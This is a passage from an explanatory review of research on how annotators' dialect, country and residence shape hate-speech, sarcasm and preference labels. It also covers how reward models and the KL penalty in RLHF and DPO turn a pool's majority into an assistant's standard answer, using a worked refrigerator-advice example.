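perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave each token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Dunn and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is the worldwide average and +1 is one standard deviation worse.

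On this scale, the largest OPT model tested averaged −1.17 for the United States, −0.84 for the United Kingdom, +0.22 for Nigeria and +1.06 for India. Mostly the same places fitted well in both families of models, although their developers had trained them on different text. The standard deviation between places within a country was 0.19 in the United Kingdom, 1.29 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia.

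Dunn and colleagues used international air travel as a proxy for how connected a place is, and found no real relationship with perplexity. Neither a country's population nor its GDP per person predicted how well the models fitted it. The best-fitting places included several cities in the middle and southwest of the United States. One would expect a different pattern if the models had learned mainly from the writing of big, well-connected cities such as New York and Los Angeles.

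This is good evidence against a simple worldwide rule that busier hubs get a better fit, at least for these models. It is much weaker evidence about villages, because every sample came from near an airport in a place with enough English tweets. Air travel is also an imperfect measure of how metropolitan a place is, because a beach resort can have more international passengers than a much larger industrial city.

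The comparison also pooled places worldwide, which could hide a pattern within each country. Suppose that Delhi fits better than a small Indian city, and Chicago better than a small American one, but that all American cities fit better than all Indian ones. Delhi would then have heavy air traffic and a poor fit, while the small American city would have light traffic and a good fit. With enough such pairs, the worldwide trend could look flat even though the bigger city fits better in both countries.

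Perplexity also measures language and knowledge together. A tweet may be hard to predict because of its grammar, or because it mentions a street market that rarely appeared in the model's training data. The models date from 2022 and were small by today's standards, with at most three billion parameters.

More recent evidence from France points the other way. *CARTE* (2026) found that models know more about the capital region than about other regions, and attributes this to what the pretraining text covers. But a Parisian can write about Brittany, so uneven coverage of regions doesn't establish where the writers come from.

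## Do annotators from different regions label the same text differently?

The phrase *ya'tik al-'afiya* means "may you have good health" in Syria and Lebanon but "go to hell" in Morocco. A Moroccan annotator who read it in a Syrian's comment could label a kind remark as abuse without realizing the mistake.

Suppose she reads another Syrian comment, a joke about somebody's weight, and understands every word. She thinks it is abusive, while a Syrian annotator thinks it is ordinary teasing. In the dataset, this looks the same as the misread blessing, because in both cases a Moroccan label differs from a Syrian one. A developer can fix a misunderstanding by sending the comment to someone who speaks the dialect. But if both annotators understood the joke, the developer has to choose whose norms to follow or find a way to keep both.

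Few studies separate disagreements caused by misunderstanding the text from those caused by different norms. Most also compare dialects or whole countries, so they give only indirect evidence about differences between city and village annotators.

### Facebook posts from ten Arab countries

Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, studied about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten countries: Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. Both worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. Annotators living in Morocco had marked each post "delete" (hateful) or "ignore" (harmless). Experts natively fluent in each country's dialect then relabelled that country's posts, and the researchers treated the experts' labels as correct.

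The annotators in Morocco matched the experts most often on Moroccan posts, 87% of the time. They were also more lenient with Moroccan posts than with posts from any other country except Saudi Arabia.

To measure leniency, Bergman and Diab used signal detection theory. It assumes that each post gives the annotator an impression of how hateful it is. Hateful posts tend to give stronger impressions than harmless ones, but the two bell curves overlap, so she has to pick a threshold and delete everything above it. In the simplest version of the theory, H is the share of hateful posts she deletes, F is the share of harmless posts she deletes, and

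d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well she tells hateful posts from harmless ones. The second, c, is her threshold, and a higher c means that she is more lenient. Here are three invented annotators:

| Annotator | Hateful posts deleted | Harmless posts deleted | d′ | c |
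|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| An outsider who understands equally well but is stricter | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| An outsider who understands less | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 |

In simple cases like these, a misunderstanding lowers d′ and a difference in norms moves the threshold, c. Bergman and Diab reported that the threshold moved, which looks like evidence of different norms. But in practice a misunderstanding can also lower c, because an annotator who half understands a post may delete it to be safe.

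Bergman and Diab offer two explanations. People who understand a post's language and context are more likely to notice the sarcasm or idiom that makes it harmless. Or annotators may give members of their own group the benefit of the doubt and withhold it from others. The Moroccan annotators were also most accurate on Moroccan posts, so their lenient decisions were probably right more often than not. Without that accuracy, the leniency could have been favouritism, which would be a reason not to have Moroccans label Moroccan posts.

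Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation because the dialects are so far apart. Bergman and Diab compare Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to Spanish and Romanian. They also list "false friends", words that look or sound the same in two dialects but mean different things. *Zahry* means "my luck" in Tunisia and the colour pink in the Levant (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine), and confusing the two would do little harm. *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco, but in Yemen it is a type of singing that became popular during the war, so a Moroccan annotator could delete a Yemeni's post recommending a song.

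Linguists usually group Moroccan and Algerian Arabic together, but Bergman and Diab report that Moroccans often can't understand Algerian Arabic, because Algerians have coined so many words for their own politics. The annotators in Morocco were also stricter with Algerian posts.

The Saudi exception probably means little. The experts judged that 74% of the Arabic posts in that set weren't Saudi, perhaps because so many migrants live in Saudi Arabia, and only about 350 posts seem to have remained. Moroccans' schooling in standard Arabic doesn't seem to explain the leniency. About 31% of the Saudi set was in standard Arabic, but so was 27% of the Algerian set, which received no such leniency.

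Some of the 87% accuracy may also come from the posts rather than the annotators. Moroccan experts agreed on 92% of the posts that more than one of them labelled, while Egyptian experts agreed on only 64%. If two Egyptians who know the dialect and the politics agree that seldom, an annotator in Morocco is unlikely to match them. The study also compared countries and didn't report where in Morocco the annotators came from.

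Evidence from elsewhere is inconsistent on whether people are harsher on outsiders. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how people rated the toxicity of posts about their own community with how outsiders rated the same posts. Outsiders gave higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. The comparison with Morocco is loose because these posts were about a group rather than in its dialect.

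### Agreement falls as text becomes more dialectal

If misunderstanding is common, annotators should disagree more about text that is further from the standard language. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, using 15 public datasets whose creators had assigned sentences to Arabic speakers at random. They used a model to score each sentence from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal), sorted the sentences into ten bands by score, and counted how often all of a sentence's annotators had given it the same label.

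Annotators labelled twelve of the datasets for traits such as sarcasm, sentiment or offensiveness. In eight of these twelve, agreement clearly fell as the text became more dialectal. The other three datasets asked annotators to name the dialect, and agreement was high for the most dialectal sentences, presumably because they contain more clues.

The fall was steadiest for sentences that most annotators had marked as harmless, neutral or not sarcastic. Keleg and colleagues suggest this is because an annotator has to understand all of a comment to call it harmless, but may need to understand only part of it to call it hate speech. For example, all three annotators marked one Moroccan comment as hate speech, which they could have done by understanding only the standard Arabic insult "you insect". This fits the pattern in the Facebook study, because outsiders who understand only the rude word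 will delete too much.

The fall in agreement may have another cause. Arabic speakers tend to use Standard Arabic for formal matters and dialect for personal ones, so dialect text may be more ambiguous even to people from the same town. Keleg and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke.

### Who gets the joke?

Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, knew the annotators' dialects. They also had the right answers, which is rare in this field. The writers of their 1,400 Arabic sentences had stated whether they meant them sarcastically, and 200 of the sentences were sarcastic. Five native Arabic speakers from a pool of 22 judged each sentence. Eleven of the 22 had grown up speaking Egyptian Arabic, six Levantine, four Maghrebi (the Arabic of northwest Africa) and one Gulf Arabic.

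The researchers scored each group with F1, which rewards finding the sarcastic sentences and penalises false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect score is 1. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the score of someone who labels every sentence sarcastic, calculated from the number of sarcastic sentences in each dialect.

| Annotators | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | Maghrebi text | Standard text |
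|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (11) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Maghrebi (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Calling everything sarcastic | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Comparing scores along a row is risky because sarcasm was common in the Maghrebi sentences (21 of 54) and rare in the Gulf ones (10 of 176), which made a high score much easier to get on Maghrebi text. The Egyptians scored 0.53 there, slightly less than they would have scored by labeling every sentence sarcastic.

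Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators tend to understand sarcasm better in their own dialect, but their results only partly support this. Native speakers did not come first on their own in any of the four dialects. On Maghrebi text, Maghrebi speakers clearly beat the Egyptians and the Gulf speaker but only tied with the Levantine speakers. On Gulf text, the Gulf speaker did much better than the Egyptians and Maghrebis but slightly worse than the Levantines. On Egyptian and Levantine text, the native speakers had no advantage.

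Egyptian may be a special case because it dominates Arabic film and television, and 21 of the 22 annotators said they knew it. That would explain why outsiders did as well as Egyptians on Egyptian text. People across the Arab world grow up hearing Egyptian jokes, while Egyptians hear far fewer from Kuwait or Algiers, so annotators from a dominant media centre could be worse at judging other people's dialects than other people are at judging theirs.

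But 22 people are too few to establish this. The Gulf row is one person, whose score of 0.40 comes from 62 judgements. Probably only three or four of those sentences were sarcastic, so one more correct guess would have changed the score a good deal. The women also scored higher than the men on all four dialects. In a pool this small, a few sharp readers could produce a difference between the sexes or between dialects. Abu Farha and Magdy acknowledge the small sample and note that the five broad labels hide variation within each region.

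The annotators also had to name the dialect of each sentence, and they often got it wrong in ways that a bigger sample wouldn't fix. Egyptians recognised 88% of Egyptian sentences, but they also labelled more than half of the sentences in every other variety as Egyptian. Levantine speakers recognised only 29% of Levantine sentences and more often took them for Gulf Arabic. Many sentences contain no distinctive words, and writing hides differences of accent. So an annotator may not realise that she is reading another dialect, and may see no reason to ask for help.

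### Do annotators know when they don't understand?

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English social media comments were, and let them answer "I don't understand". They removed those answers before comparing the ratings and still found substantial differences between world regions, which they link to moral values. On the face of it, this is good evidence that norms differ even where everyone understands the text.

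Annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 3% in Latin America and the Arab countries and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Americans are unlikely to find American comments harder to understand than Brazilians do. It seems more plausible that some people are readier to admit confusion, or that native speakers are quicker to notice when they have missed something. Either way, some of the remaining ratings must have been based on misunderstandings.

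In CREHate, a dataset covering five English-speaking countries, annotators could answer "I don't know" when asked whether a post was hate speech. South Africans gave that answer for about 4% of the posts from South Africa, while Australians gave it for 14% of the same posts.

### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate from 1,580 posts in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. Of these posts, 980 came from an older dataset that mostly reflects North America, and 150 came from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people in each of those four countries and five in the United States labelled every post, and the majority in each country decided that country's label.

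All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Some of the splits are hard to predict. One British post contained a slur for Travellers, and the majority in every country except Australia called it hateful.

The 56.2% figure makes national differences look larger than they are. Hate speech is hard to judge, so any two groups of five people will disagree about many posts. To measure this disagreement, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 people who had labelled each post. The groups' majority labels matched on about 81% of posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for two countries. Nationality therefore lowered agreement by about two percentage points for the average pair of countries, and by seven for Singapore and South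 Africa.

One can roughly estimate the same effect on the headline figure, the 56% of posts on which all five countries agreed. If random groups split four to one and three to two in the same proportions as the countries did, all five would agree on about 61% of posts. That difference is real, but most of the disagreement between countries would also have appeared between random groups.

Some of the difference between countries may come from recruitment and age rather than national culture. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators on one platform in the United States, another in Singapore and a third in the remaining countries. About 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans, so a gap between those two countries could partly reflect age.

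To find out why annotators from different countries disagreed, two of the researchers read 400 disputed posts and assigned a likely reason to each. They attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, chiefly sarcasm, and 38% to subjectivity, such as strong views on a divisive topic. Broadly, ambiguity leads to misunderstandings and subjectivity to differences in norms, so both seem to matter a good deal. The assigned reasons are informed guesses, since the researchers didn't ask the annotators what they were thinking, and the two researchers agreed only moderately before discussing the posts.

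### Attitudes to a dialect

Norms also differ within one country. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then gave them questionnaires about their beliefs. Five of the posts were in African American English and contained nothing vulgar or prejudiced. One was about people who still get excited over new Jordans, the basketball shoes.

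Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were a little more likely to call the posts in African American English racist. The correlation was only 0.089, so scores on the scale account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings (0.089² ≈ 0.008). Annotators with higher scores also rated openly anti-Black posts as less racist, and that correlation was much stronger, at −0.57.

Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate African American English as more offensive than Black annotators did, and people who believe in "correct" English to object to it as well. The first study supported neither prediction. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and the annotator's race again made no clear difference. Many of the posts in the second study also contained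 swearing, which conservatives had objected to in the first study, so the dialect may not have been the only reason for their ratings.

Race is an imperfect stand-in for dialect, because many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and some who do may dislike seeing it in writing. Still, the result suggests that a developer who tries to fix a pool by recruiting the right number of Black annotators, or villagers, could change the labels very little if attitudes vary as much within each group as outside it.

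### Group averages and individual people

Two groups of annotators can differ on average even when knowing someone's group barely helps to predict their labels. This weak predictive power is the main objection to worrying about annotators' backgrounds at all. In the refrigerator question, for example, 55% of city annotators might prefer the answer about the app, compared with 45% of village annotators.

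Guessing one annotator's choice from where she lives would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With equal numbers from each place, residence would account for just 1% of the variation in choices ((0.55 − 0.45)² = 0.01). But if you asked 1,000 people in each place, you would almost certainly find a majority for the app in the city and a majority for the neighbour in the villages, because individual quirks cancel out in a large pool, while a slight tendency shared by a group remains.

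The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a person thinks like the average member of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing annotators' groups helps predict their individual labels. They trained a model on about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, with a separate component to learn each annotator's habits. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

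None of the group components significantly improved the model's score. For women, for example, the score was 62.23 out of 100 without them, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups.

The test was demanding because the model had already seen how each annotator labelled other comments. Once you know that someone objects to every swear word, learning that she is 60 adds little. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can still be useful when you know nothing else about a person, and they didn't test region or residence. Their result is a good reason not to treat one villager's labels as representative of all villagers, but it doesn't show that a pool of city people and a pool of villagers would produce the same majority labels.

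More recent work on sexism also finds that labels vary much more with the text than with the annotator. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people. Their model estimates a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between annotators and 0.30 between languages. They report that demographic factors account for only 8% of the variation in labels, but that number appears to be a mistake. A model of this type also has a fixed noise variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. This noise is 7.7% of the total and appears to be what they reported as 8%, so the figure is not an estimate of demographic influence.

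By the same arithmetic, differences between tweets make up about 79% of the variation and differences between individual annotators about 13%, so the text matters most, as Mohammadi and colleagues say. Their figures for world regions are harder to interpret. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.06 times as high for annotators in Africa as for otherwise similar annotators in Europe, but 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white ones. Multiplying the two gives a Black annotator in Africa about a third of the odds of a white annotator in Europe (0.06 × 5.5 ≈ 0.3). Two very large effects in opposite directions can be a sign that a statistical model has not separated them reliably.

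Whether an annotator's background matters also depends on the task. For the POPQUORN dataset, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people who matched the American population in sex, age and race. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, people in their early sixties gave ratings 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25, and Black annotators gave ratings 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators. Men and women barely differed, and education made no clear difference.

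Education did matter when people rated the politeness of office emails. Those with a college degree rated the same email about 0.15 points less polite, on a five-point scale, than those who had finished only high school. People with graduate degrees also gave slightly better answers in a test of reading comprehension. The effect of education is perhaps the most relevant finding for an annotator pool full of graduates, such as the one behind InstructGPT. An assistant trained on such a pool might learn a stricter idea of politeness than most of its users have, wherever the graduates live, though most users would never notice a difference this small.

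### City and village

None of these studies compared annotators in cities with those in villages, so they provide no effect size for that difference. Pei and Jurgens included gender, race, age and education in their analysis, but not region or urban residence. The Arabic studies recorded country or dialect. Direct tests must be rare if they exist at all. The closest is a survey of rural and urban Mechanical Turk workers by Flores-Saviaga and colleagues, which compared the workers' attitudes but not their labels.

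The differences measured between countries are not reliable estimates of the differences between regions within a country. Singapore and South Africa differ in history, law and religion, and in which insults people know. A Kent village and London share most of these. But a villager in Upper Egypt may speak a dialect that people in Cairo find hard to follow, and the gap in labels there could be larger than the one between Australia and Britain.

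The size of any urban-rural difference in labels is therefore likely to vary widely between languages. Where village speech differs greatly from the annotators' own, misunderstanding alone could produce a large gap. In much of the United States, where a farmer and an accountant can easily read each other's posts, only a difference in norms would remain, and the evidence on norms suggests that it would be small for any one person.

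These studies are also about hate speech, sarcasm, sexism and manners. None of their annotators had to say which of two helpful answers they preferred. Residence could well matter more for that choice, because whether "book a repair for this afternoon" is good advice depends on how far you live from a repair shop. An annotator in Cairo and one in a village might agree about every insult in the dataset and still pick different answers to the refrigerator question.

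Testing for regional differences would take more people than most annotation studies recruit. A study needs about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between their average scores. Pei and Jurgens had 262 annotators for their offensiveness task. Even if they had asked where everyone lived, a representative sample of that size would have contained only about 50 rural Americans.

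## How does the pool's majority become the model's standard answer?

Suppose city and village annotators choose differently on the refrigerator question, and city annotators make most of the comparisons. An assistant trained on these same choices could still give the neighbour answer fairly often, or it could give the app answer almost every time, depending largely on one setting in the training procedure.

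### From choices to scores

A reward model has to turn a large number of choices into a score for each answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure, which starts with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that an annotator picks A is

P = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. With only two answers and plenty of comparisons, the fit is exact, and the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins:

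r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Let A be the app answer and B the neighbour answer. Suppose city annotators supply 80% of the comparisons and pick A 90% of the time, while village annotators supply the other 20% and pick A 20% of the time. Overall, A wins 76% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76), so the gap is ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15.

The formula has no term for who made each choice, so a pool in which everybody mildly favoured the app, picking it 76% of the time, would produce the same gap as this divided one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the person the reward model describes, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices together. In this example, the mythical user shares the city dwellers' preference but holds it somewhat less firmly, and does not resemble any villager.

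### From scores to answers

The next step trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. If developers did nothing else, the assistant would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were tiny. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a pool that splits 51% to 49%. The majority's answer scores only slightly higher, but that is enough for an assistant that simply maximises its score to choose it every time. They call this "preference collapse", and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it most affects groups with little preference data.

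Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the assistant as it stood before preference training. The procedure maximises

average score − β × distance from the reference model,

where the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. A large β keeps the assistant close to where it started, and a small β lets it chase the score. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's removes the rescaling and leaves

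odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(gap/β).

Their own method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but aims at the same solution, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equally often. With the pool above and β at 1, the trained assistant gives the app answer 76% of the time, which matches the pool. With β at 0.5 it gives that answer 91% of the time, and with β at 0.1 more than 99.99% of the time. Village annotators chose the neighbour answer four times out of five, but with β at 0.1 a villager would almost never see it.

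These values of β are plausible, since Xiao and colleagues trained small models at all three. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, but developers often stop earlier, which leaves the assistant somewhere between the reference model and that end point. A real reward model also scores millions of possible answers with one network, so the score gap between any two answers depends partly on what annotators chose in other comparisons.

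### Would a representative pool fix it?

The obvious remedy is to recruit more villagers. This table shows how often the assistant would give the app answer if the groups' shares of the comparisons changed but their tastes did not.

| City share of comparisons | App answer's share of wins | App answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 76% | 91% | over 99.99% |
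| 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| about 43% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 39% | 10% |
| 20% | 34% | 34% | 21% | 0.1% |

With equal numbers of city and village annotators, the app answer wins only 55% of comparisons, because the city annotators in this example agree with each other slightly more than the villagers do. Yet at β = 0.1 the assistant still gives the app answer about 88% of the time. City users would get the answer they would have picked about 81% of the time, and villagers about 27%.

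The two answers tie when city annotators make up about 43% of the pool (0.9 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.57 ≈ 0.5). Below that share, the neighbour answer becomes the standard one, and at 35% city users mostly get the wrong advice. Changing the pool changes which group the assistant serves, but a representative pool alone does not make it serve both. Roughly 43% of Egyptians live in urban areas, so a representative Egyptian pool with these preferences would be almost evenly split, and a few extra recruits from either group would determine the standard answer.

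Raising β to 1 would make the answers more varied, but each person would get one at random. With the equal pool, a villager and someone in Cairo would each get the app answer 55% of the time. Reproducing the pool's proportions, as Xiao and colleagues propose, makes good sense when someone asks for a restaurant idea, but less sense when half the answers are useless to the person asking.

A high β also preserves whatever the reference model already favoured. Suppose its training text was so urban that the model gave the app answer 99 times out of 100. If annotators then preferred the neighbour answer in 60% of comparisons, the assistant would still give the app answer about 98% of the time at β = 1, but only 63% of the time at β = 0.1, because a lower β exaggerates the pool's majority.

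Xiao and colleagues found that starting odds this lopsided are common. When they had Llama-2-7B produce two random answers to the same prompt, the model usually gave one nearly all of the probability. They suspect length is part of the reason, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability. But these odds compare two exact texts. The advice to use an app could be worded in thousands of ways, so the odds between two pieces of advice may be much closer to even.

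The example is also harsher than real life because it includes only two answers. A third answer could suggest trying a repair app if one covers your area, and otherwise asking a neighbour for fridge space tonight. Both groups might well prefer it, and then even a heavily urban pool would teach the assistant to give it.

### What happens with more than two answers

When there are three or more answers, the one the reward model ranks highest is not always the one most annotators would choose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as where the annotator lives. They proved that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the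 others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

Suppose a third answer suggests standing the food in cold water, and that annotators rank the three answers like this:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City (60%) | App | Neighbour | Cold water |
| Village (40%) | Neighbour | Cold water | App |

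The app answer beats each of the others 60% to 40%, so its Borda count, the average of its vote shares, is 0.6. The neighbour answer gets 40% against the app answer and 100% against the cold water answer, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores the neighbour answer highest, although the app answer would win a majority vote against either rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this mismatch among the known failures of Borda voting, but here it helps the minority, and many people would call the result a reasonable compromise.

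The compromise is fragile, however. Without the cold-water answer, the app would win 60% to 40%. Whoever picks the candidate answers can therefore change the outcome without replacing any annotators or changing their minds.

Annotators could also change which answer wins by misreporting what they like, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the city annotators pretended to like the neighbour answer least, its Borda count would fall to 0.4, cold water's would rise to 0.5, and the app would win with 0.6. A contractor paid by the hour to judge one pair at a time has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users clicking thumbs-up and thumbs-down might have more.

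A comparison also fails to record how much the preferred answer matters to the person choosing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a few seconds of reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Similarly, the app answer might save someone in Cairo ten minutes and the neighbour answer might save a villager a week's meat, but each choice would count once.

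Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. They also found that the problem disappears when hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every answer. That may describe tired or careless annotators, but it doesn't describe city people and villagers, who differ more on some answers than on others. They acknowledge that counting how strongly people feel is also risky, because it gives more influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

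Gölz and colleagues calculated how far an assistant that learns from comparisons can fall short of the average satisfaction it could achieve if developers knew exactly how much everyone liked each answer. In the worst cases, the shortfall under standard training grows exponentially with how decisively people choose between answers. Under Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, the worst-case shortfall grows only in proportion to that decisiveness. These are limits for the most unfavourable populations one can construct, not estimates for Egypt or anywhere else.

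There is some evidence of such blending in real data. Anthropic published a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time and the model trained on harmlessness did so 4% of the time. The combined model fell in between, at 25%. However, the two halves differed in the annotators' instructions rather than in where the annotators lived, and people given opposite instructions probably disagree far more than people from different places.

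### When annotators would accept several answers

A forced choice can also make annotators look more divided than they are, since someone who picks the app answer may think the neighbour answer is fine too. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Consensus*. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, dialect, language policy and working life, and drew on Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts.

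On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers won majority approval. Chua and colleagues conclude that a system that keeps only one winner discards answers most people would accept. They open with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The usual answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, but Malaysia itself dates from 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Someone in Sabah could reasonably prefer 1963.

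The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. On the stricter measure, all three people accepted more than one answer on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The approvals weren't really random, since participants explained each judgement in writing and the explanations that Chua and colleagues quote are sensible. But the count itself is not evidence that the extra answers reflect distinct regional or cultural views.

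The comparison with reward models is also loose, because Chua and colleagues didn't train one. If annotators found two answers equally good, they would split about evenly in a forced choice, the reward gap would be close to zero, and the assistant would go on giving both. But a low β magnifies a slightly uneven split. At β = 0.1, a pool that divides 55% to 45% between two acceptable answers produces an assistant that gives the more popular one 88% of the time.

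The study recorded the participants' home states but not whether they lived in a city or a village. Eleven of the 20 lived in Kuala Lumpur, neighbouring Selangor or Putrajaya, the administrative capital, while only five had grown up there. A pool like this could look metropolitan if classified by current address, but quite mixed if classified by where people grew up. Chua and colleagues also assigned prompts at random, so three people from the peninsula could have judged a question about Sabah.

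### When the candidate answers are too alike

Annotators can reveal a preference only if they see answers that differ in the relevant way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that developers' usual way of producing candidate answers often fails to provide such differences. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers had selected some of these answers to reflect opposite values. For example, when the prompt asked for ideas for redecorating a living room, one answer stressed personal style and another stressed practicality and durability.

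People within every country varied widely in what they chose, but the 21 language models that the team tested did not. In English, the models' answers leaned consistently towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of participants' preference scores. When a model produced four answers to the same prompt, 60% to 80% of these sets had no answer that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security.

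Zhang and colleagues then tested whether annotators could overcome this. They used prompts from PRISM, the dataset that drew on people in 75 countries, and had GPT-4o pick the more traditional answer in each pair, simulating a pool of annotators who all had the same preference. They trained a small Llama model on the choices and measured how often its new answers were more traditional than its old ones, so that 50% would mean no change. The figure was 56% with the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 different models, and 81% when they told a single model to write four answers representing diverse values.

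A unanimous pool barely changed the assistant when the answers were too similar, and one sentence in a prompt did more than adding 20 models. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, which is a weakness of the experiment. On hand-labelled PRISM pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people about 86% of the time for traditional values and 78% for security.

The team used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. At an earlier count, the dataset had 192,137 comparisons from 3,196 people, and 63% of the comparisons were in languages other than English. More than 2,500 comparisons have at least ten annotators each, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. But the dataset is less representative than the survey. Its balanced subsets, for the United States, India and Brazil, match the population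 on age, gender and ethnicity but not on region, and neither the survey nor the dataset was balanced between cities and villages. Traditional values can't be used as a proxy for living in a village either, since many people in Cairo hold them.

### How much do annotators still decide?

Developers now use model judges for much of this work, as the Allen Institute did for half of OLMo 3's preference pairs. Although a model judge doesn't come from any city or region, its choices can still resemble some people's more than others'.

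Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 openly available models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, and compared the ratings with those of American crowd workers and other annotators whose backgrounds were on record. When not told whose view to take, the models came closest to white and college-educated annotators. They matched men and women equally well. In models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as judges, the average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly the same as moving a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale.

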